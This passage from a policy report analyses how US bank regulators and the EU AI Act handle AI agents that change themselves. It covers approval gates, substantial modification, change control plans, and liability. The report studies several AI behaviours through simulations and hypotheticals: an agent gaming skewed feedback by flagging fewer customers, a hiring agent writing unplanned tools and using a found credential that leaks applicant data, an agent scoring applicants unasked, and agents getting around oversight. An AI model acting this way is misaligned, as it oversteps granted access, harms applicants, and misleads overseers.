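The exclusion also removed less than it might seem to, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies state that they won't criticise a bank just for not following it. But banks do lack a shared account of good practice for agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers must work out many concerns about AI, and agents in particular, for themselves.

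Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, points out that supervision of models assumes a bank can point to a particular version with an owner, a test result and an approval, but an agent that continually rewrites itself has no such version. Akhtyamov proposes keeping the model's weights fixed and allowing changes only to the harness. Each change must pass through a "gate", which tests it on past cases and records the result before the change takes effect.

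The gate compares the proposed version with the current one, looking at cases where a particular kind of error is possible. If there are n such cases, and the new version fixes b errors but introduces c, the improvement is:

g = (b − c) / n

The gate accepts the change only if the whole 95% confidence interval for g is above zero and the new version gets wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

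Akhtyamov tested this in a simulation of a bank screening customers for warning signs, such as bad press or political connections, after a supervisor had reinterpreted the rules. Over 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes. None of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. A second version without the gate accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. It let through 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

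The feedback caused this, because analysts in the simulation reviewed every customer the system flagged but only 5% of those it cleared. The feedback therefore included all of the system's false alarms but few of its misses, so the system could improve its apparent record by flagging fewer people. A real bank could have the same problem, since it has more reason to review customers who trigger alerts than those who don't.

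The results come from simple programs, not language models, and the correct fix was always among the available options. They show that the gate can separate good changes from bad ones, but not that a real agent would propose good ones. People also had to write the supervisor's new interpretation as a rule first. When the gate tested changes against the old interpretation, it rejected all of them. At the most difficult setting, the gate blocked the correct fix in half of the runs. Still, a bank could adopt such a gate today, and it would give an examiner a record of each change, the reason for it and its test result.

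In April, the federal agencies said they would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request imposes no new rules but helps the agencies decide whether to act (The Daily Record, 2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, went further in September, when their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month, state attorneys general also urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). By October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount,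 Sources Say*).

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for the systems that US law had called artificial intelligence. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest (OCC, 2026). The OCC had cited rapid change as a reason to leave agents out in April, but in November cited it as a reason to update the framework regularly.

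The framework focuses on what an agent can do and how much harm a failure could cause. The OCC notes that a simple agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists suggestions about tools and drift. A bank may document an agent's permitted actions, data and systems, and assess its risk, before release and again after a material change. It may also monitor an agent more closely the faster it changes, and treat broad access to tools as a security weakness. Some principles for managing conventional models "may be instructive" too.

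Suppose a bank's customer-service agent writes itself a tool that can issue refunds. An examiner from the OCC could use its supervisory framework to question whether the bank had listed refunds among the agent's permitted actions, and whether it had treated the new tool as a material change. The bank would not have been required to do either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. To compel the bank to act, the OCC would have to show that the bank had broken a law or handled the agent in an unsafe or unsound way.

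## When a change in an agent makes it a new system in law

A US bank can largely decide for itself whether its agent's new tool is a material change, but the provider of a high-risk system in the EU has to apply a legal test. If a change after release amounts to a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and must go through another conformity assessment. This is the AI Act's main way of making a provider formally reassess a product it has already sold. Lawmakers took the test from product safety law, where a person usually makes the change, and it is hard to apply to an agent that changes itself.

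### The test in Article 3(23)

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, quotes the definition in full. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. As a formula:

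substantial modification = unforeseen AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose altered)

Suppose an agent writes a small program to read an unusual file format. Nobody foresaw the program, but if it is secure and does nothing else, the agent still complies and has the same purpose, so the provider needs no new assessment. A change that the provider did foresee is not a substantial modification even if it harms compliance, though the provider would then be breaching the requirement that the agent no longer meets.

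The definition doesn't specify who or what must make the change, so changes that an agent makes to itself can qualify. Under *Article 43* in the European Commission's text, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if it stays with its current customer. One employer's copy of the hiring agent could therefore need reassessing because of something it did on that employer's computers.

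*Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, seems to set a lower threshold than the article. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" compliance, while the article applies only if compliance "is affected". The hiring agent's email helper would need assessing under the preamble's wording because a new program might be insecure. Under the article's wording, the provider could wait until it knew that the helper was insecure or broke another requirement. The preamble helps courts interpret the article but can't override it.

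A new assessment can reuse parts of the old one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding manual on EU product law. Under the Guide, a company doesn't have to repeat tests or redo documents for anything the modification didn't affect. For the email helper, the provider would probably repeat its security and logging tests but not its tests of how well the agent reads CVs. Even so, if an agent wrote a significant new tool every week, its provider could never finish one assessment before the next was due.

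The Blue Guide also has its own test for software updates. An update is substantial if it changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues argue that this test suits firmware updates and patches but not agents, which may change a little with every task and without anyone supplying them again. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. Article 43 removes part of the mismatch, because a new assessment doesn't depend on anyone supplying the system again. But the provider must still decide which of several hundred small changes, if any, was a substantial modification.

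### Changes that the provider planned

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the change must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives periodic retraining as an example, if the provider defined in advance which updates it would allow and how far performance might shift.

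An agent with a memory arguably "continues to learn" even when its model's weights stay the same. The preamble describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and an agent that ranks applicants differently because of its notes fits that description well.

Tools are harder to classify. The email helper is arguably a new way to perform an existing function, since the agent could already send email. A tool for publishing job adverts would add a function, which goes beyond adapting how existing ones work. Either way, the exception wouldn't cover the email helper, because the provider never planned for it.

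The Act also uses two standards for planning. Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, while the exception for learning systems requires the provider to have pre-determined them. A provider that writes "the agent may create software tools" in its assessment has foreseen tool creation in general but has hardly pre-determined any particular tool. If foresight alone were enough, the stricter conditions in Article 43(4) would serve little purpose, so the provider of a learning system probably has to meet them. No court has had to decide this yet, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

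### Three classes of change in the hiring agent

Nannini and colleagues sort changes in agents into three classes:

- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing tools from a documented list, learning from the conversation within a session, and looking up stored documents. It isn't a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks.
- **Continued learning** means updating the model's weights or otherwise shifting its decisions on the basis of data from use. It may be a substantial modification unless the provider covered it in the first assessment.
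- **Emergent drift** includes finding new ways to use tools, building up a memory that gradually changes what the agent does, going beyond the documented uses, and getting around human oversight. The authors consider this the hardest class.

The four changes in the hiring agent fall out as follows:

| Change | Class | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Chooses among its three approved tools | Anticipated adaptation | No, if the provider tested and documented this |
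| (b) Uses notes on past candidates in its rankings | Continued learning or emergent drift | Unclear |
| (c) Writes and keeps an email helper | Emergent drift | Probably |
| (d) Starts to recommend promotions | Emergent drift | Unclear |

Choosing among approved tools is the easiest case, but the provider must have considered combinations of tools as well as each tool alone. For example, the agent could use only approved tools to read every application in the database and email them all to a manager. A provider that assessed each tool separately might not have foreseen this.

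The notes could belong to more than one class. Looking up stored text is anticipated adaptation when the provider wrote or chose the text, but it can produce drift when the agent writes the text itself and its rankings shift as a result. The legal answer therefore depends mostly on what the provider planned. If the provider specified what the agent could store, how often to repeat the bias test, and how large a gap between older and younger applicants would trigger a reset, changes within those limits would be pre-determined. If it documented only that the agent had a memory, a growing bias against older applicants would affect compliance in a way it hadn't planned for. It would still be difficult to say exactly when the agent became a new system.

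The email helper is the strongest case for a new assessment. Nobody anticipated it, and CERRE says that adding functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously may affect compliance. But whether these twelve lines of code make the agent a new system could depend on the provider's harness. If only the approved email tool keeps a log, emails sent through the helper go unrecorded and the agent no longer meets the record-keeping requirement. If the harness records every outgoing connection, the logs may still be adequate, though the provider would have to check whether the helper is secure.

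The obvious remedy would be to delete the helper, which would return the agent to the version the provider assessed. The test doesn't expressly cover a modification that is undone after three weeks. A regulator would probably accept the deletion as a correction, but the messages sent before then would still have come from an agent that nobody had assessed.

Whether the promotion advice changes the hiring agent's "intended purpose" depends on how those words are read. The provider states that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, which an agent can't rewrite. On a literal reading, the agent's purpose is still to rank applicants, and the promotion advice falls outside it. On a broader reading, the purpose has changed in substance, because the Act treats promotion and recruitment as distinct high-risk uses. CERRE considers that a shift from one listed use to another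 can be assumed to be substantial, though its example involves an HR department that chose to make the shift.

A regulator might instead argue that compliance is affected, because the provider never tested the agent for bias among current employees. The provider could reply that accuracy under the Act is judged against the intended purpose, which doesn't include promotions. Neither argument is clearly right. It is also uncertain who would have to carry out a new assessment when neither company chose the new use.

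### A recruitment tool in five versions

CERRE's June 2026 paper discusses a similar product. A retailer buys a high-risk system that its maker assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings. CERRE concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the maker did not anticipate them in the first assessment.

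The paper then describes four smaller changes and leaves the answer open for each:

1. The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies. Recruitment is still the listed use, but the assessment covered only entry-level jobs.
2. HR regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups.
3. HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings page. No code or training data change, but different people get interviews.
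4. The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy.

The vendor has a good argument that it foresaw the settings change, since it built the settings page. The argument is weaker if HR picks an extreme combination that the vendor never tested. Extending the system to all vacancies is probably more serious than it first appears, because a system that ranks shop assistants well may have no sound basis for ranking accountants. CERRE wants the Commission to clarify how far a purpose can expand within one listed use before the change counts as substantial.

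Replacing the model is likely to be the most common of these changes, because agents mostly run on models from outside suppliers. The February 2026 experiments showed that models differ widely in how safely they reuse their own tools, so switching models could change an agent's safety even if the harness stays the same. The vendor could plan for this by specifying in advance which tests a new model must pass, including tests of the tools it writes. This would give a regulator much more to rely on than a general statement that the vendor "may upgrade the model from time to time".

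### A hospital where an approved update causes harm elsewhere

A provider can also follow the rules on planned changes and still make someone else's system less safe. CERRE imagines a hospital with four high-risk systems from different vendors. Each has its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days of surgery.
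- System B advises on how much anaesthetic to give and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration after surgery. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients whom A rates as high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to reduce false alarms.
- System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

A's provider releases an update that retrains the model on data from more recent patients and improves its accuracy for elderly people. The update follows a change control plan the provider declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But A's scores now mean something slightly different, and B and C may receive inputs outside the range their makers tested.

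For example, the new version of A might rate a 78-year-old as low-risk when the old version rated the same patient as high-risk. C's makers set its thresholds to suit the old ratings, so C might now wait for a larger drop in blood pressure before alerting a nurse. C could perform worse even if A's new rating is more accurate and nobody has changed C.

The legal test is hard to apply here because it covers one system at a time. A changed as planned, and C became less safe without any change to its software. Nobody assessed the four systems together, so there is no baseline for judging whether the combination has changed. C's provider must monitor its system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant, which might reveal the problem. Requiring A's provider to warn the other providers before an update would work better, but CERRE finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies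 in the chain should notify one another of changes.

Agents could make such cases more common because they depend on many outside services. If the maker of the hiring agent's recruitment database added automatic summaries of applications, the agent might start to rank people based on those summaries, even though its provider had changed nothing.

### Why a provider might assess more than it needs to

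A change can make an agent a new system in law only if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment, so a provider can reduce its future duties by covering more possible changes in that assessment. CERRE describes the assessment's breadth as a strategic choice that determines how the burden of reassessment falls on the companies involved.

A broad assessment is useful if the provider has done the work. The hiring agent's provider might let the agent write a hundred different tools before release, test them for security flaws, and set rules to block the dangerous ones. Employers would then get a safer product, and the provider would have fewer surprises. But writing a broad description takes much less work than testing broadly, so the provider could write that the agent "may create any tools needed for recruitment" and later claim that it had foreseen the email helper.

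The Act limits this tactic by requiring the provider of a learning system to describe the planned changes in detail in its technical documentation, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The provider must also manage the risks it foresees, so if it claimed to have foreseen dangerous tools, it would be open to questions about why it did nothing about them. But the provider of a recruitment system normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to approve the description before release, and a vague one may be discovered only after an incident.

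Some providers may prefer a narrow assessment because it costs less at the start, and because a customer that later makes an unforeseen substantial change may legally become the system's provider and have to assess it. This is riskier for an agent that changes itself, because there may be no customer to hold responsible for the change.

Small changes can also add up to a substantial modification. Fifty new tools might each be too minor to matter but together turn a CV-ranking program into a general HR assistant. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check for this kind of cumulative change. A check every three months, for example, would suit self-changing agents well because nobody would have to identify which tool made the modification substantial. CERRE is cautious about the extra work for companies, and argues more generally that routine updates should stay outside the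 test so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the work or gave input, although the author alone is responsible for the views. The concern about routine updates is still reasonable, because a provider that delays a security fix to avoid a new assessment makes its customers less safe.

### The FDA's change control plans

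The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way to approve changes in advance. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device.

As Ferrario and Hatherley describe the FDA's framework, the plan combines two documents. The "pre-specifications" list the kinds of change the maker expects to make to the model. The "algorithm change protocol" describes the methods and controls that will keep the device safe and effective as the model changes. A quality system and monitoring of real-world performance accompany the plan. In later guidance, the FDA also asks the maker for an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

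Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. For example, a company that sells software for reading chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol would specify where the images come from, which test set the company will use, and how accurate the new version must be. If a retrained version missed the required accuracy, the company couldn't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease, could require a new application.

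*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical agents by Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls these plans the "regulatory hinge" for agents that improve themselves. It notes that regulators designed approval for a "frozen artifact", and that a plan lets a maker specify in advance how a model may change. Such a plan works for retraining because the maker knows what the software is for and can test each version against the same standard.

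Open-ended tool creation is much harder to fit into this framework. Zhu and colleagues describe research on medical agents that decide which new tools to build, including one called MACRO. Such an agent is useful partly because it can meet needs that its maker didn't predict, but the pre-specifications require the maker to predict the changes. The protocol has a similar problem, because a maker can prepare a test set for a better scan reader but not for a tool whose function nobody knows yet.

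A narrower plan might work. It could let the agent write tools that only read files, run in a sandbox and have no network access. Each tool would have to pass fixed security tests before the agent could keep it, and a person would review anything else. The agent would be less flexible, but the maker could honestly claim to have planned for the agent's tools.

The hiring agent's provider could write the same kind of plan under Article 43(4), but it would approve the plan itself. FDA reviewers can reject a vague plan before the device goes on sale, which discourages manufacturers from claiming to have foreseen every change.

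### Whether it is still the same system

The legal test reflects an older philosophical problem about when a changed object remains the same. Ferrario proposes that an AI system remains the same over time only if three things do: what it is for, which standards it must meet in its setting, and how well it meets them.

To illustrate the problem, Ferrario describes software that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. Unless the provider planned the changes in advance, the clinicians are right under Ferrario's test, because the software now has to meet different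 standards.

Ferrario and Hatherley express the third element, how well a system meets its standards, as a function. They measure n qualities at time t, which gives a list m(t) = (m₁(t), …, mₙ(t)). A function L then assigns each possible list to one of K levels:

T(t) = L(m(t))

Suppose the hiring agent's provider measures three things, with these invented results:

| Measure | At release | Six months later | Provider's limit |
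|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings that recruiters agree with | 91% | 93% | At least 85% |
| Gap in shortlisting between younger and older applicants | 2 points | 9 points | At most 5 points |
| Outgoing emails that appear in the log | 100% | 60% | At least 99% |

If breaching any limit puts the agent in a lower level, T has fallen, even though recruiters now agree with the agent more often. By Ferrario's test, the agent is no longer the same system. The provider would have missed this if it had tracked only agreement with recruiters. That agreement might rise because the agent had learned to copy the recruiters' biases.

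The method depends on the provider's choices, as Ferrario and Hatherley acknowledge. No single set of measures or limits is correct, and a provider that sets generous limits might never record a change of level. A list of measures drawn up before release can also miss a new capability. If the provider hadn't thought to compare outgoing emails with the log, the helper would have left T unchanged. Ferrario presents the approach as a conceptual aid for audits, and nobody has validated it as a compliance procedure.

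Self-changing agents also make it hard to tell whether copies are the same system in law. Ferrario points out that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same one. This seldom matters for conventional software, since every customer on version 4.2 has the same program. But if 300 employers use the hiring agent, each copy may soon have different notes and tools. If one copy writes an insecure tool, it is unclear whether only that copy is a new system, and whether the authorities can order a correction for the other 299.

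### Permitted changes that mislead users

A lawful change can still cause mistakes. People who work with a system learn when to trust it, and that knowledge may be wrong after an update. Ferrario and Hatherley use "update opacity", a term Hatherley coined, for cases where expert users can't tell why an updated system gives a different answer to the same input.

For example, a recruiter might notice that the hiring agent undervalues people returning from a career break, and get into the habit of moving them up the list. If the agent later used its notes to correct the fault, the recruiter would be correcting it a second time, and the shortlists would still be wrong even though the agent had improved.

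Ferrario and Hatherley identify several causes: the relevant information may be unrecorded, inaccessible to the user, or too technical or long to use in the time available. With an ordinary update, a developer at least knows what changed and can write release notes. An agent that updates its own memory overnight may not explain what changed unless the provider designs it to.

Users who were told about every change would miss the important ones, so the paper proposes thresholds for notification. The provider would notify users when a permitted change became large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. For the hiring agent, the provider might tell recruiters when the ranking of a fixed set of sample CVs had shifted by more than a specified amount. Notification is cheaper than a new conformity assessment and would help with the many changes that don't require one.

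### A new tool does not make a new model

The rules for general-purpose models have a separate test for modifications. According to CERRE, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company may become the provider of a modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification as an indication of such a change if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

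If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would need more than 10^25 to cross the threshold. Writing a tool or a note runs the model without training it, so it adds nothing to this total. The hiring agent could write ten thousand tools and its underlying model would still legally be the original. Most retraining on a customer's data would also fall far below the threshold.

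This makes sense for the model, whose weights haven't changed. But computing power is a poor guide to what an agent can do. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent solved more problems than its predecessor because it could write its own tools, even though both used the same Claude model. The legal consequences of such a gain have to come from the test for systems, which leads to a new conformity assessment only for high-risk systems.

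### The missing guidelines

Several of these questions could have official answers before the high-risk duties begin. Article 96 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. It sets no deadline for them, but it requires separate guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws by 1 August 2027.

In January 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the AI Office was drafting guidance on various practical issues for publication that year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December.

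CERRE recommends that guidance on substantial changes include lists of changes that do and don't qualify, and that it cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, safeguards and human oversight. Under changes to the surrounding system, CERRE lists new external tools and the code that turns a model into an agent. Such guidance would at least confirm that a change can be substantial when the model's weights stay the same, but it would have to go further to cover tools that the agent adds itself.

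CERRE also suggests borrowing a method from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which defines substantial modification in a similar way. Draft guidance under that law based the assessment of a software update on whether it introduces new threats, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The European Commission has since issued final guidance, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The draft criteria would probably cover the hiring agent's email helper, which opens a new route for applicants' details to leave the company. They wouldn't cover the biased notes, because bias isn't a security threat, so the AI Act's guidelines will need additional criteria for fairness and accuracy.

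Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guidance ahead of the Commission. Its conformity assessment guide has a section on what to do after a substantial modification. Providers can use it to prepare, but authorities in other member states don't have to follow it.

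## Who is responsible when an agent chooses its own uses and tools

The test for a substantial modification helps only if the agent was already high-risk. A general office assistant usually isn't, so nobody has assessed it for work such as hiring. If it starts doing that work without being asked, it is unclear who has to make it comply. Responsibility is also hard to settle when an agent picks its own tools, because one tool can involve several companies that have never dealt with one another.

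### How the stated purpose sets the risk class

A system's risk class depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the provider must assess before release. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it.

What customers do with the system later doesn't normally change its class. Even misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee is not in itself part of the intended purpose, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). This rule makes sense, since a company that sells spreadsheet software shouldn't take on the duties of a recruitment vendor just because one customer ranks applicants in a spreadsheet.

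The rule works less well when the software decides how to carry out a vague request. For example, an office agent's provider might rule out use in recruitment in all its materials. A manager who wants the HR inbox tidied then asks the agent to clear it. The agent finds 140 job applications there, scores them without being asked to, and drafts rejections for the 100 with the lowest scores.

Scoring applicants is a listed high-risk use. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission reads "recruitment or selection" broadly enough to include software that scores CVs even if a recruiter makes the final decision. But the agent's stated purpose hasn't changed, so neither has its risk class. The duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it doesn't require the agent's provider to consider whether the agent might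 start scoring applicants, even though the provider is best placed to predict this.

An agent can move into a high-risk use while doing a routine task. Simon and colleagues report that the Commission would treat giving shifts to the most punctual workers as a high-risk use, but not allocating office space or lunch breaks. An agent asked to fill next week's rota might give shifts to the most punctual workers when the manager expected something closer to allocating lunch breaks.

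### Article 25 and the general assistant

Article 25 of the Act deals with products that change after sale. A customer, distributor or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

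The last case, Article 25(1)(c), is the one that matters for general assistants. The company that changes a system's purpose takes on all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider must normally supply information, reasonable technical access and other help.

CERRE applies this rule to a chat assistant that runs on a general-purpose model and isn't sold as high-risk. In the simplest case, a company connects its own software to the assistant, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a new purpose, even though it hasn't changed the assistant technically.

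The next two versions are less clear. In the first, a company gives the assistant to all its employees. Its HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. In the second, university lecturers use it to draft exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade students' answers against those solutions themselves. In both cases the assistant influences a type of decision listed in the Act without making it, and CERRE finds no obvious point at which the purpose has changed.

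In the final version, the provider makes the assistant agentic by adding outside tools, planning and reasoning. Once a customer connects it to systems across the organisation, the assistant may take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for that. CERRE concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a choice to deploy them for it.

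The article is hard to apply here because it requires that a company changed the purpose. In the inbox case, the agent's provider had excluded recruitment, the manager asked only for tidying, and the agent itself can't owe legal duties. A regulator could argue that the employer changed the purpose by giving the agent access to the HR inbox. But that argument could make almost any company that connects an assistant to its shared files a provider by accident.

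A narrower reading, which seems fairer, would make the employer responsible only once it knew what the agent was doing and let it continue. If the manager read the draft rejections and sent them, the employer would have adopted the ranking as its own. This reading has a serious weakness, because an agent with permission to send email could reject all 100 applicants before anyone at the company knew.

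CERRE also points out that general assistants have no conformity assessment against which to measure changes in their purpose. It wants the Commission's AI Office to explain how Article 25(1)(c) applies to agents of this kind, and to assistants that gradually come to do high-risk work through employees' everyday use.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The European Commission has answered part of this question in draft. In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said agents were covered "mainly" by the rules on general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). How the Commission classifies these systems therefore matters a great deal for agents. On 19 May it set out its approach in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and it took comments until 23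 June.

Under the draft, a provider can't stay out of the high-risk class by leaving its system's purpose vague. If its materials present the system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, so one sentence in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales examples promote a high-risk use.

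This would settle many of the hard cases. If a provider advertised an office agent as able to handle any task in a business, the agent would be high-risk from the day it went on sale, and the provider would have to assess it for recruitment before any customer's copy opened an HR inbox. Nobody would need to work out who had changed the agent's purpose. That question would remain for agents like the one in the inbox case, whose provider had properly excluded recruitment.

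The general part of the draft doesn't mention agents, but the part on listed uses does. Enzai, a company that sells AI compliance software, quotes the passages. When several AI systems form a larger one and together influence a decision, the Commission treats the combination as a single system when deciding its risk class. This includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", if they jointly serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

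A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent extract facts from CVs, a second score them and a third draft the rejections. It also couldn't rely on Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks. A program that sorts CVs into fixed categories without judging them may qualify on its own, but not if it belongs to a larger system that influences key aspects of the hiring decision. Systems that profile people never qualify.

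Because of the word "intended", this covers three agents that a vendor sells as a hiring package, but it may not cover three general agents that begin ranking applicants while working on something else. Treating the agents as one system also doesn't establish which company is the provider if each agent came from a different company. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could address this.

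The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the guidelines by early December 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed them as drafts in August, and Enzai expected a final version in late 2026 or early 2027.

### One email helper, four companies

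Responsibility is easier to assign for the hiring agent from earlier sections than for a general assistant, because the hiring agent is high-risk and has a clear provider. The email helper it built still raises questions of responsibility. Suppose the helper needs a service to deliver its messages. On the employer's network, the agent finds a key to the marketing department's account with a mail-delivery company outside the EU, and writes the helper to use that account. The delivery company keeps copies of the messages, and an outsider later steals applicants' details from those copies.

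| Company | Its part in the leak | Main duties under the AI Act | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its model wrote the helper | Document the model; manage systemic risk if the model is in that class | That this agent wrote a mail program |
| Agent's provider | Its harness let the agent write and keep the helper | All the provider duties for high-risk systems | Which outside service the helper calls |
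| Employer (deployer) | It left the key where the agent could read it | Follow the instructions, oversee the agent and keep its logs | That the helper exists |
| Mail-delivery company | It delivered and stored the messages | Possibly a written agreement with the agent's provider | That the sender is an AI agent |

The agent's provider bears the most responsibility. Its duties apply to the whole system, whichever company's model wrote the code, and it chose to let the agent create tools that connect to outside services. The employer would have breached its own duties if the instructions told it to keep such keys away from the agent. EU data protection law applies separately, and under it the employer would probably be responsible for where the applicants' details went. The model maker is harder to hold responsible for a single leak, since its model may have written good code that someone then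 ran with the wrong account.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply tools, services or components used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The hiring agent's provider can sign one with the model maker and the approved email service, but not with the mail-delivery company, which the agent picks in the middle of a task.

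In *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, an article on Enzai's website, Donnelly objects that Article 25(4) assumes the companies already have a relationship. Read literally, Article 25(4) might put the mail-delivery company in breach of a duty it could not have known about. The provision also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so if the agent had built its helper from public code, that code's developers would have no duty to the provider under it.

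Donnelly calls the result a "many hands problem", a phrase from the legal writer Jones. Several companies contribute to an outcome, but none fully knows what the agent decided, where the data went or whether the whole arrangement complied with the law, and each can plausibly blame another. The Act's preamble encourages companies in the chain to cooperate, but Donnelly notes that it creates no binding duty to do so.

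The problem is worse when an agent's work crosses company boundaries. Nugteren distinguishes such cases from products in which one provider runs several agents together, because that provider can at least see them all. The hiring agent began as a single-provider product and moved towards the cross-company case when it wrote the helper. The law names a company with the main responsibility for a high-risk agent like this one, so what is missing is mostly information. If a general agent starts doing hiring work, there may be neither enough information nor a company with the main responsibility.

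Public information about the safety of agents is limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 leading agents and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. For 23 of the agents, it found no information about testing by outsiders. A developer may tell paying customers more than it publishes, and the index came out before the high-risk duties began. But an employer choosing between these agents would usually have had little evidence about how safely they behave, and the owner of an outside service would have had even less.

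### Agentic tool sovereignty

Jones's main argument, in *Agentic Tool Sovereignty* (2025), is about agents that call other companies' tools across national borders without a person choosing the tools. Jones calls the Act's compliance framework "structurally inadequate" for such agents, in a passage that Donnelly quotes. Sovereignty here means control over which tools an agent uses and whose laws those tools operate under.

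A company buying a mail service would normally check where the service stores data and negotiate a contract before sending anything. The hiring agent skipped those steps when it began using the marketing department's key. By the time anyone reviewed the choice, applicants' details were in another country, where a European market surveillance authority would have had difficulty inspecting the mail-delivery company. Ordering the provider to delete the helper would stop further messages but wouldn't recover the copies already sent.

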